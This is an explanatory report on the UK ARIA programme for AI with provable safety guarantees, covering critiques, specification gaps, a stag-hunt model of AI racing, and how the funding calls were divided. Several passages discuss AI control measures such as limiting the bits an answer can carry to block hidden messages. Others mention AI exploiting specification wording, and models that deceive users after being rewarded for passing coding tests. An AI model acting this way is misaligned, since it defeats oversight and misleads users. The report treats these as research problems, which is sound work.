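In her reply, Ammann similarly thought the approach suited electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on particular individuals' decisions. Large numbers of people can be easier to model than one person, since their differences partly average out. She hoped that many narrow applications would add up to wide coverage.

But she also presented the approach as a way to use AI systems that might be able to manipulate the people who talk to them. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology for that purpose. If the answer was to use such systems only on tasks with checkable solutions, the commenter wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable work those tasks make up.

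Ammann's post partly answers the first question. If a proof shows that a solution is correct and unique, the AI system can only give that solution or decline, so its response carries at most one bit of information. That leaves almost no room to hide a message or a harmful side effect. If the specification allows 1,024 solutions, the choice among them can carry up to ten bits, and she suggested accepting a limit of this kind where uniqueness is too hard to prove. Most practical problems have a great many acceptable solutions, so the commenter's question about the fraction remains open.

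The two sides disagree most sharply about biology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gave the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably refuses dangerous sequences. Dickson objected that predicting the effects of a new virus would mean simulating a whole human body at the molecular level. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thanked for feedback on the paper, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals needed something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

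Ammann replied that a cautious test could be much simpler. It would check whether any protein that a virus makes could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus would be unable to infect people. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, a drawback she accepted for the sake of caution.

This illustrates over-approximation well and answers the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough. But it still needs reliable predictions for every pair of proteins. The machine in the original example also had to reject sequences for toxic substances as well as pathogens, and this approach doesn't cover toxins, which can hurt somebody without a virus entering any cell.

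*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) falls between the critics and the advocates. It lists guaranteed safety by design as an area worth researching, but notes that verifiable world models "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests guaranteeing only some parts of a system, so that people have fewer things to control actively.

### "Harm" may resist definition

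Even with a correct world model, people have to decide what to prove. Critics expect a capable AI system to exploit any difference between what people mean by a word such as "harm" and how they define it in writing.

Most of the replies avoid defining harm in general. Ammann would have engineers mark the states that a system must not enter, such as a load of 10, and specify good performance separately. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision, but nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues also exclude specifications that reward more of something without limit, so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and has no reason to push further.

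This reduces the incentive to exploit the wording, but the separate performance target restores some of it, for example if a controller can save money through power cuts too short to count towards the safety limit.

Research on software shows that a specification can easily fail to capture what its author meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because the specification didn't require the result to include all the shared elements. Doing nothing would also satisfy Dalrymple's sample specification.

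An automated test caught the mistake. The test takes an example with a known answer, such as [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and checks that the specification accepts it. It then substitutes a wrong answer, such as the empty list, and checks that the specification rejects it. Across the full evaluation, this method found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

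Lahiri argues that the user is the only final authority on the known answers. The tool TiCoder therefore looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs give different outputs, and the user decides which output is right. For the shared-elements program, the user might decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

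AI systems can also draft the specifications. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, AI-written conditions on a program's output caught one bug in eight and missed the rest. The bugs they caught included some that an established tool had missed.

Ammann put Lahiri's article on the reading list for her 2026 thesis, and the same approach could work for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues had already suggested having AI systems generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. But the questions would be much harder. A programmer can tell at a glance whether [2, 2] is the right output, while a person judging a specification for a power grid might have to compare scenarios in which different neighbourhoods lose power, and the people affected could reasonably disagree.

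Lahiri's evidence also comes mainly from small, self-contained functions, and the article lists extending it to software with many interacting parts as an open problem. The objection is manageable for overloads, collisions and other events that engineers already know how to define, but nobody has a good answer to it for harm in general.

### Proofs may not scale to large AI systems

A proof about a neural network has to cover very many calculations in every situation the network might face. Ammann wrote in 2026 that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". Her preferred alternative, a neural certificate, still requires a checker to confirm that the danger score behaves properly in every state. Twenty components with ten possible states each already have 10²⁰ combinations, so the checker needs shortcuts that cover many states at once, and a crude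 shortcut will make it reject safe controllers.

The backup design avoids most of this, because the proof doesn't depend on the size of the main controller. Ammann noted that the verifier only has to check a short way ahead, at least two steps, to confirm that the backup could still recover. But the design needs a safe state to return to. A grid controller can shed load or fall back on older methods, but a chatbot can't take back dangerous instructions once somebody has read them.

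Looking a short way ahead also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would last only for short periods, as long as the verifier keeps renewing them. The risks still add up, as they did with repeated handovers in the substation, so a daily limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of failure allows about a 3.6% chance of a failure over a year.

Another option is to replace the neural network with an ordinary program. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm and an undisputed specification, and it is unclear how much of a frontier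 model's behaviour could be written as a program that people can verify.

Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic can settle every mathematical question. Two papers apply limits of this kind to AI safety. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces the limit to individual cases that contain more information than a fixed formal system can describe, so faster computers would not help. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies an impossibility theorem to the gatekeeping of AI agents and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

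These theorems limit the plan less than they seem to, because a gatekeeper doesn't have to approve every safe program. Engineers can design a controller to be easy to verify, and if the gatekeeper rejects a safe one, they lose only the benefits of using it. The theorems do rule out a universal gatekeeper that is never wrong and never rejects anything safe.

People worry less than they once did about the effort of finding proofs. Dickson accepted that AI would help find them, but doubted that it would help soon enough with models and specifications. AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs, which makes his distinction more important. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up the modelling too, partly by looking for surprising consequences of a draft model, though she did not want to automate the work completely.

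### A certified system may lose to an uncertified one

A provably safe system can still fail to attract customers. In the first thesis, Dalrymple wrote that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives. Hatfield-Dodds thought formally verified tools would not be acceptable substitutes, and wrote in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that they would be "uncompetitive" if people were supposed to use them instead of generally capable AI.

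Dalrymple's answer was to look for applications where unreliability was already preventing automation and an existing method provided a baseline. A certified grid controller would then have to beat the current way of running the grid, which is much easier than beating the best AI available. This argument is persuasive for industries where operators already have to demonstrate safety, but not very persuasive for office work, where companies can adopt an uncertified model at once and correct its mistakes as they go.

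Dalrymple and colleagues also expect verification to become cheaper with repetition. A developer has to run a thorough set of tests again for each new AI system, but could reuse the same specification and verification methods. That would reduce the cost of getting a certificate, but the certified system would still have to operate cautiously. In the substation, an uncertified rival could start from level 3 while the certified controller had to start from level 1, and the certified operator would bear that disadvantage every day. If new records let the engineers lower the highest plausible chance of a rise from 0.25 to 0.22, the controller could start from level 2.

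The law could also prohibit uncertified competitors. Tegmark proposed banning artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds. He compared this to the rules that keep untested drugs off the market. A ban would solve the competition problem wherever it applied, but companies elsewhere could carry on. By 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

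Critics and advocates come closest to agreeing about software. A verified program competes with an unverified one that does the same job, and much of its world model is the rules of a programming language, which people wrote and can look up. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured using AI to build such software. Another commenter on Ammann's post thought this part was worth saving, despite considering most of the wider plan either in its infancy or "vaporware". Hatfield-Dodds added that verified software is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself, since a powerful model can behave dangerously even when every program around it works as specified.

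## How was the plan meant to reduce the danger from advanced AI?

A certified controller for a power grid would not stop another company from releasing a dangerous AI system. Dalrymple hoped to reduce that risk by showing governments and AI developers that there was a safe way to get some of the benefits of advanced AI. They might then agree to rely only on that method until society could defend itself against dangerous AI.

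### From a demonstration to an agreement

Dalrymple called this the programme's "most aspirational theory of change". It starts with a successful demonstration in one narrow field, which would help to persuade scientists around the world of four things:

- Developers can get useful work from frontier AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.
- Such systems could eventually defend humanity against "rogue" AI, meaning AI that does harm outside anyone's control.
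- The defences could be ready in less than 15 years.
- In the meantime, the restricted systems would provide more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

Rival developers would then have a reason to accept the restriction, because it would be temporary and they would still earn something while it lasted. Once the defences were good enough, the developers could lift the restriction and use superhuman AI freely.

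In a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple gave an example of such a defence. A powerful AI system could run a factory that makes protective equipment, as long as engineers could prove that the factory's robots would only ever make masks and not, say, drones. A large supply of masks would limit the damage from an engineered virus, whoever or whatever had created it.

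Dalrymple thought most people were too pessimistic about how long the research would take. On a chart in the thesis, he showed them expecting the method to need 30 years of research and deliver 3% of the value of unrestricted AI. A successful programme would shift that perception to 13 years and 6%, and he expected the method to actually take 10 years and deliver about 17%. These numbers are all his own estimates. He recalled a similar disagreement in 2022, when he predicted that the method would take 5 to 10 years to develop and the AI researcher Connor Leahy told him 30 to 60.

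Later in 2024, Dalrymple proposed first steps towards international cooperation, such as joint workshops, research visits and working groups. He wanted to begin mainly with countries whose citizens don't need UK security clearance to research sensitive technologies. That group includes the United States but not China, and a lasting agreement would have needed both countries.

### A game with two players

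An appendix to the thesis tests the argument with a simple model from game theory. Two players are racing to develop advanced AI. Each chooses either "safe", which means using only AI with quantitative guarantees, or "mainstream", which means developing AI in the usual way. Dalrymple made these assumptions:

- Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, and safe AI has a 0.6% chance. An accident is worth 0 to both players.
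- If there is no accident, winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1, and losing to a mainstream winner is worth 0.1.
- Safe AI earns 16.9% of normal returns for ten years, after which the restriction ends and returns go back to normal.
- A safe winner shares the benefits, so the loser gets 99% as much as the winner.
- If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one chooses safe, that player wins 5% of the time.

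The value of safe AI depends on how much the players care about the future. Dalrymple discounted future returns by 5.33% a year, the main US interest rate at the time. At that rate, the first ten years account for 40.5% of the value of the whole future, and everything afterwards accounts for 59.5%. Winning with safe AI is therefore worth

> 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.663,

and losing to a safe winner is worth 99% of that, or 0.657. The expected payoffs to a player are then:

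> Both choose safe: 0.994 × (0.663 + 0.657)/2 ≈ 0.66
>
> The player chooses safe, the rival mainstream: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08
>
> The player chooses mainstream, the rival safe: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51
>
> Both choose mainstream: 0.5 × (1 + 0.1)/2 ≈ 0.28

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
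| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The player does better by matching the rival's choice. If the rival chooses safe, choosing safe yields 0.66 rather than 0.51, and if the rival chooses mainstream, choosing mainstream yields 0.28 rather than 0.08. So there are two *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. Both players are safe in one and mainstream in the other. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but any of them can give up and catch a hare alone.

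Both players prefer the safe equilibrium, but a player who chooses safe alone gets the worst payoff in the table. The choice therefore depends on trust. If a player thinks the rival will choose safe with probability q, safe is the better choice when

> 0.656q + 0.080(1 − q) > 0.508q + 0.275(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 57%.

This calculation uses Dalrymple's estimate of the reality, but players act on what they believe. If the programme succeeded and people came to expect 13 years and 6%, as he hoped, the payoff when both choose safe would fall to 0.53, while a player who chose mainstream when the rival chose safe would still get 0.50. The agreement would then be possible but fragile, because safe would be the better choice only for a player at least 87% sure that the rival would choose it too.

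Dalrymple wanted the programme's tools to supply some of that trust. One reason for making the modelling and proof-checking software public was that rivals could use it to check certificates for each other's AI systems. He noted that cryptography might let them do this without revealing the systems. But a certificate for one AI system can't show that its owner isn't secretly training another. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that a country could hide a data centre under a mountain, and that it wouldn't give off a telltale signature the way a nuclear test does.

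### How much the result depends on the inputs

The most important number in the game is the 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI. Dalrymple chose it with a mathematical rule for being "minimally confident". If the true probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, an estimate of 50% can be wrong by at most 50 percentage points, and any other estimate could be wrong by more. This is a sensible way to avoid a very large error, but the estimate is not based on evidence about AI.

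With the other inputs fixed, the safe equilibrium disappears when the chance of an accident is below about 34%. The stag hunt then becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which mainstream is each player's better choice whatever the rival does, but both would be better off if both chose safe than if both chose mainstream.

| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | Best choice if the rival is safe | Best choice if the rival is mainstream | Payoff if both are safe | Payoff if both are mainstream |
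|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Safe | Safe | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 50% | Safe | Mainstream | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| 25% | Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 5% | Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Even if mainstream AI could never cause an accident, two safe players in Dalrymple's game would get 0.66 each and two mainstream players only 0.55, because he assumed that a safe winner shares almost everything and a mainstream winner shares almost nothing. Much of the benefit of cooperation in the game therefore comes from sharing. A safety proof can't guarantee that sharing, so a treaty would have to secure it.

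The result also depends on how patient the players are. Dalrymple's appendix includes a version with a discount rate of 1% a year, for players who care about the distant future. Ten years of lower returns then matter much less to them, and the safe equilibrium holds until the chance of an accident falls to about 9%. So a patient government might accept the restriction at a level of risk that a company answering to investors would ignore.

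The 0.6% accident rate for safe AI looks very optimistic for a method nobody had built, and Dalrymple did not apply his rule for expressing ignorance to it. If he had set this rate at 50% too, mainstream AI would always be the better choice. But his argument does not require near-perfect proofs, because the safe equilibrium holds as long as the chance of an accident with safe AI is below about 24%.

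The safe equilibrium does require the restriction to end. If safe AI earned 16.9% of normal returns for ever, two safe players would get only 0.17 each, and both would prefer to race. The defences against rogue AI affect the game only by determining this end date, because they would make it safe to lift the restriction. The 5% threshold for economic value matters very little. If the restriction lasted 13 years or less, the safe equilibrium would exist even if safe AI earned nothing during that time. At 15 years and 5%, the equilibrium narrowly fails, since a player facing a safe rival would get 0.50 from choosing mainstream AI and 0.48 from choosing safe AI. At 14 years and 5%, it just holds.

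A game in which two identical players each choose once is also a poor model of the AI industry. Suppose there are five rivals, each independently choosing safe with the same probability, and a single mainstream developer can spoil the agreement. With the same payoffs, each rival would have to be about 89% likely to choose safe before it made sense to join them.

The leader of the race would also be harder to persuade than the others. A player with an 80% chance of winning a mainstream race would need to be 69% confident that the rival would cooperate, while the rival would need only 29% confidence. Because the players choose only once, the game leaves out inspections, penalties and responses to cheating. These are the usual ways to enforce an agreement, and they could make cooperation easier than it is in the game.

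### Dalrymple's change of mind

In January 2026, while he was still programme director, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. For the new estimate, he assumed no further progress on alignment. Later that year he told The Cognitive Revolution that he put the chance of doom below 5%.

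Extinction is not quite the same as an "accident" in the game, but his estimates can still be compared with the game's thresholds. His old estimate was above the 34% threshold, in the range where two players could rationally agree to be safe. His new one is far below that and also below the 9% threshold for very patient players. At a 5% chance of an accident, a player facing a safe rival would get 0.94 from choosing mainstream and 0.66 from choosing safe.

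In the interview, Dalrymple called slowing down a "dominated strategy" for many of the players, as his game implies, meaning that it does worse than an alternative whatever the others do. He said alignment was going well enough that developers had less to fear from their own AI systems than from a rival who secretly broke the agreement. He added that some would rather race than have everyone slow down. That last claim goes further than his original game, in which two safe players always do better than two mainstream ones. It could be true if losing were less disastrous than he had assumed. If the loser of a mainstream race kept half the value instead of a tenth, then at a 5% accident risk two racing players would get 0.71 each, compared with 0.66 for two safe ones.

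He also blamed events outside the game. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (tutor vals and davidad, 2026), an online dialogue with a pseudonymous AI safety worker, Dalrymple said he had strongly favoured international governance in 2023 but no longer saw much hope in it. He said governments had lost interest in AI safety, freely downloadable models were becoming more capable, and China was making progress towards producing its own advanced chips. In the podcast he treated the chips as the most important reason. He argued that even if China's effort failed, its leaders had enough reason to expect success that they would not agree to slow down.

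He still thought the United States and China could reach a narrower agreement, because it would not stop either country from racing. Both could keep their most capable models from the general public, or release them only with filters that block dangerous requests.

Dalrymple's optimism about alignment rests on evidence that other people can't easily check. From about 2016 he had worried that an AI system could become brilliant at strategy without any moral sense, just as AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go without learning from human games. He began to change his mind in 2025, after talking to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In *Dialogue* (Alfour and davidad, 2026), he argued that the most efficient way to make an AI system capable involves teaching it almost every human concept, including what it means to be good. He thought recent models had learned that concept well enough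 to make alignment much easier than he had expected.

Dalrymple also cited published research showing that models trained to write insecure code can start to praise Hitler in unrelated conversations, which suggests that many kinds of good and bad behaviour are linked inside the model. He inferred that training a model to be good in one respect should improve it in others. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that this evidence influenced him less than his "non empirical vibes".

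Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple's opponent in *Dialogue*, objected that the models regularly lied to him. Dalrymple agreed that they often try to deceive users, and blamed this partly on training that rewards them for passing coding tests. Alfour also warned that people who spend many hours talking to a chatbot gradually adapt their judgement to it. Dalrymple conceded that he would have stayed away from language models if he had only wanted to protect his own thinking. This concession weakens his testimony, since his conversations with the models are his main evidence.

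Several people who work on frontier models are more worried than Dalrymple. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still "on easy mode" because models aren't yet truly superhuman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That is several times Dalrymple's estimate but would still be too low to support the safe equilibrium at his original discount rate.

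Dalrymple's figure is also lower partly because it doesn't count biological humans losing all their power to AI, which many people would call a catastrophe. He considers this inevitable within about a century and doesn't think it is necessarily bad. Only one of the five dangers that make up his remaining risk is that he is wrong about AI systems becoming wise. The others include engineered diseases and a war fought with military AI.

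He still thought the programme had a point. He told tutor vals that a 5–8% risk was "unacceptable", and that the world would have done better to pause AI development in 2023. By 2026 he thought a pause would leave society with AI systems that were already dangerous in the wrong hands, and without better ones to help defend it. He now expects many well-behaved AI systems and some rogue ones. The well-behaved systems could form a coalition against the rogue ones, but they would need to prove to one another that their software and designs were sound, which formal verification could let them do.

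While directing £59 million of public money, he also argued that the AI industry should pay for more of this work, because otherwise taxpayers would cover the cost of harms the industry creates.

### Resilience without an agreement

In the 2026 thesis, Ammann dropped the agreement between rivals from the programme's strategy because she thought it had become less likely to come in time. She kept the part about defending society and made it the main goal. ARIA gave a related reason for changing the applications work, saying that rapid progress had disproved an early hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. An agreement among a few leading developers offers little protection once anyone can download a model capable of serious harm.

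The new strategy is to use AI to produce software, hardware and control systems that come with proofs, so that critical services are harder to attack and less likely to fail. It also aims to let organisations adopt useful AI that they would otherwise be afraid to trust. The strategy doesn't require rivals to cooperate, so a hospital that installs verified software is better protected immediately, whatever AI developers in other countries do.

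Dalrymple's first strategy was to keep the most dangerous systems from running outside a gatekeeper, whereas the new one is to limit the damage, on the assumption that some will. It works best against cyberattacks, which Dalrymple has said are fundamentally easier to defend against than other kinds of attack, such as biological ones. Attackers can also look for unverified software, so the protection depends on how widely people use the tools. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other organisations after the programme ends.

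## How was the money divided and awarded?

ARIA opened six calls for proposals between April 2024 and June 2025, with £45.5 million on offer. It planned to follow three of them with a second phase, worth about £11 million in all.

| Call | Opened | Budget | Awards planned | Planned second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 11 April 2024 | £3.5m | 10–16 | £1.9m |
| Applications | 7 August 2024 | £5.4m | About 10 | £8.2m or £8.4m |
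| Sociotechnical integration | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m | 2–6 | £1m |
| Platform and interfaces | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 | None |
| Machine learning: writing proposals | 2 April 2025 | £1m | Up to 5 | See next row |
| Machine learning: main award | 25 June 2025 | £18m | 1 | None |
| Total | | £45.5m | | £11.1m–£11.3m |

ARIA gave both figures for the second applications phase in the same document, £8.4 million in the summary and £8.2 million later. With either figure, the calls and second phases add up to nearly £57 million, about 96% of the £59 million. ARIA did not explain in the calls what the other £2.2–2.4 million was for.

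The tooling area, which included the theory, sociotechnical and platform calls, was to get £24 million. Machine learning was to get £19 million and applications nearly £14 million.

### Why the calls came in this order

Each area had to address one of the doubts Dalrymple had described, and Dalrymple's revised thesis set a test for each area. The tooling area had to produce software that let experts who aren't mathematicians write models and safety specifications. The machine-learning area had to train a controller that had a proven limit on risk and still outperformed uncertified controllers, though only in simulation. The applications area had to get an organisation to use such a system in its everyday operations.

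Dalrymple thought success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile, but some areas depended on others. Researchers could not train a certified controller without a language for the certificate, and a grid operator could not adopt a controller until someone had trained it.

ARIA started with theory because, it told applicants, most of the thesis depended on progress in that work. Applications came second, after the public comments on the first thesis. By the end of 2024, ARIA had offered only £12.3 million. It opened the two most expensive parts, the platform and the machine learning, in 2025.

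A funder can limit its losses this way, by paying for cheap research first and stopping if it fails. But ARIA's timetable did not quite allow for that. In its first machine-learning call, ARIA set out when each area would hand work to the others:

- May 2026: the machine-learning organisation approves the platform teams' requirements for the software.
- July 2026: ARIA narrows the applications down to between two and four.
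- September 2026: the theory teams hand over a full definition of the modelling language.
- August or September 2027: the platform teams finish the software, and the machine-learning organisation takes over its maintenance.
- End of 2027: the applications teams deliver products or pilot deployments.

The platform teams were due to start in June 2025, more than a year before they would receive the finished language. ARIA planned to decide after 12 months whether each team should continue, which would still be about three months before the language was due. At that point, it could judge how well a team understood what the software had to do, but not whether the finished theory worked as software.

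The applications teams would have had prototypes to work with, but only about four months with the completed software. The timetable also relied heavily on the machine-learning organisation, which did not yet exist. When ARIA cancelled the award for that organisation, the software lost its planned maintainer.

### Many small grants for theory

The theory call was open to individuals, universities, companies, charities and public research bodies. Most of the money was for people based in the UK, but applicants elsewhere could be funded if their work would make the programme more valuable to the UK. ARIA often asks for a short concept paper before a full proposal, but for this call it skipped that step and gave applicants longer to write the proposal. The deadline was 28 May 2024, and ARIA planned to announce its decisions six weeks later.

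Reviewers considered how much a project would add to the programme, whether it differed from work under way elsewhere, and whether its plan was clear and feasible. They also considered how it would handle ethical and legal risks, and the team's skill and motivation. The sixth criterion, benefit to the UK, applied only to applicants from abroad in this call. ARIA used the same six criteria in the next three calls, but applied the UK criterion to all applicants and normally expected more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK.

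ARIA asked each applicant to pick one problem that the final modelling language would plausibly need to solve, rather than propose a complete language, and to define success precisely enough that a computer could in principle check it. Applicants also had to explain how the project differed from what they would have done without ARIA, which gave them a strong incentive to describe their plans as new. ARIA applies the same test on a larger scale to whole programmes.

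Some of the terms were unusual for academic research. ARIA was willing to let early-career researchers lead projects, and to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time so that they could concentrate on the work. It also invited people who make videos and tutorials to apply, because few engineers know the mathematics involved.

ARIA planned to survey all the programme's grantees in confidence twice a year about how useful and collaborative the theory teams were. It described the survey and its other measures as a way to approximate each team's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory for dividing credit in a group. A member's Shapley value is the average of what that member adds on joining the group, across every possible order of joining.

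Suppose team A's notation is worth 2 on its own, team B's proof method is worth nothing on its own, and the two together are worth 10. B adds 8 if it joins after A and nothing if it joins first, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. A's is 6. B gets substantial credit even though its work is useless alone, which encourages teams to build things that others can use. A survey can only roughly approximate this calculation, and it might favour teams whose methods their colleagues already know.

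ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards but eventually listed 22 projects. If they shared the original £3.5 million, the average was about £159,000 for roughly a year's work. According to the list, UK universities lead 13, and universities in Italy and Estonia lead three. Two went to independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci. The other four went to small organisations outside universities.

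Many of the projects use *category theory*, a branch of mathematics that studies objects by how they relate and combine. One of its tools is the *string diagram*, which shows processes as boxes joined by wires. An engineer could draw boxes for a wind farm, a battery and a town, with wires for the electricity flowing between them. If each box has a precise mathematical meaning, the theory determines the meaning of the whole diagram. It also ensures that the result is the same whether the engineer first joins the wind farm to the battery or the battery to the town.

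This is useful for a programme that needs many kinds of model to fit together. Six of the 11 mathematical themes that ARIA welcomed in the call came from category theory. At least nine of the 22 project titles mention category theory or one of its tools, including the titles of both independent researchers' projects. ARIA also invited other approaches, as long as they did not clash with probability or with reasoning about cause and effect.

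Because so many teams use the same mathematical language, their results should be easier to combine. But this also makes the programme depend on a specialised field that most of the intended users, such as grid engineers, have never studied.

Three grants show how much the theory projects vary:

- Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford is working on the formal certification of AI agents, AI systems that take actions rather than only answer questions. Of the three, this is closest to the gatekeeper itself.
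- Vanessa Kosoy's project applied learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can reliably learn from limited data, to AI safety. It was based at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience.
- David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK works on "double categorical systems theory", which keeps track of two kinds of relationship at once. One is how systems plug together, and the other is how a system compares with another, such as a simplified version of itself.

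ARIA planned to choose one grantee in the second phase as lead author of a single, dissertation-length definition of the language. The first phase was due to end in September 2025. A year later, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed at least 11 of the 22 projects as active and at least seven as closed, including Kosoy's. ARIA therefore seems to have supported about half of the projects beyond the first phase, though some may have had extensions rather than new grants.

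### Applications before the tools existed

The applications call invited two kinds of applicant. Product developers would design something for a particular industry, and organisations such as grid operators would explain what they needed and give the developers data and feedback. Proposals could be no longer than four pages.

The teams had 12 to 15 months to study their customers' needs, find data and write models. They had to write the models by hand because the programme's own tools were not ready. ARIA wanted each team to produce a "curriculum" of test problems, from simple to complex. A team working on deliveries might start with one warehouse and two lorries and build up to a national network. The other areas would use these problems as benchmarks, so these relatively cheap pilot studies would help to define success for the whole programme.

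ARIA advertised the call on Find a Tender, the government's website for public contracts, even though it is exempt from the main procurement rules. In the notice, ARIA described a competition with negotiation and estimated that two to four groups would advance to the second phase, but it did not give a budget. In the part of the form for naming a body that can review the award, ARIA wrote that this was not applicable and referred readers to the 2022 Act.

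ARIA left verified software out of the call, although it considered the field "highly suitable" for a simpler form of the gatekeeper. It reasoned that AI researchers already thought such software was possible and valuable, so a success would not change anyone's mind. This was consistent with ARIA's own test for programmes, but it excluded the field that became the programme's main target in 2026.

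One of the teams, from the start-up HASH, studied pharmaceutical supply chains. Its leaders, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients, according to ARIA. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists two other projects. One, at the University of Birmingham, is on manufacturing biological medicines, and the other, by the AI company Mind Foundry and the engineering firm WSP, is on ageing infrastructure. These projects are much closer to a company's product research than to the category theory in the first call.

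### Choosing the limits and writing the software

A proof that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 does not show that 1 in 10,000 is the right limit. Dalrymple first placed the problem of choosing the limit in the machine-learning area, but later moved it to tooling because he wanted several academic groups to work on it in public.

The *sociotechnical* call, for research on how the technology should fit into society, offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months. ARIA sought experts in law, economics, politics and the social sciences. They could propose ways for the public to discuss safety limits, mathematical rules for combining conflicting preferences, or plans for sharing the economic benefits of automation.

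One of ARIA's examples was the *societal risk curve*, which safety regulators already use in fields such as nuclear energy. It plots the severity of an accident against how often society will accept it. A curve might allow an accident that kills ten or more people once in 10,000 years, but one that kills 100 or more only once in a million years. Dalrymple's sample specification had a single limit on the chance of harming anybody, so it treated both accidents alike. A curve would let the specification set stricter limits on more severe accidents.

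ARIA funded six teams, the most it had planned for. If they shared the whole budget, the average award was about £570,000, more than three times the average theory award.

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on AI systems that follow the law. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to combine people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about AI specifications. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute want better formal models of society. Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations is designing ways to govern organisations that develop advanced AI.

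The sixth team, from Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, works on verifying AI systems without revealing private information, which could help rivals check each other's certificates. One of its leaders, Mirco Giacobbe, also has a theory grant to study supermartingales, the type of danger score used in the substation example.

In February 2025, ARIA opened the £14.2 million call for the platform and its interfaces. The platform teams would turn the theory into professional software that checks proofs, keeps a history of changes to each model and controls who can edit it. The interface teams would design the screens where experts review models, question an AI assistant or watch for unexpected behaviour in the real system.

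ARIA mainly wanted software companies for this work. It ruled out general software development, products built around a chatbot, and any approach to AI safety that did not involve formal, quantitative guarantees. The platform projects would last 27 months and the interface projects 30. With three to six teams, awards would average between £2.4 million and £4.7 million.

Other grantees would judge the results. Platform teams had to meet the requirements of the theory and machine-learning teams, and the interface teams' success would depend on reviews from users across the programme. This would show whether the software suited its first users, but not whether anyone outside the programme wanted it.

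Longterm Wiki lists one platform award, to the Topos Institute for CatColab, a tool that lets groups build and verify models together. The wiki dates the award to September 2024, five months before the call opened, so either the date is wrong or ARIA made the award outside that call.

### One £18 million award for machine learning

Dalrymple first divided the machine-learning work into separate parts, then decided to give all of it to one organisation. The four main tasks were to write world models, reason about them reliably, verify that plans were safe and train controllers. He expected progress on each to depend on the others. A single organisation would also be easier to secure, which mattered because others could misuse the results.

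ARIA wanted a non-profit based in the UK, either new or linked to an existing institution. For-profit companies could not apply, and neither could universities that wanted to host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect either to have strong enough governance and security. A leading AI company could set up a non-profit and share its brand, staff and money with it, but the non-profit would need its own board and legal structure.

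ARIA first offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals for the main award. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time people. Five teams sharing the full amount would have received an average of £200,000 each, more than the average theory project received for a year. The money could also cover legal and accounting advice on setting up an organisation. The teams could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice to discuss their ideas.

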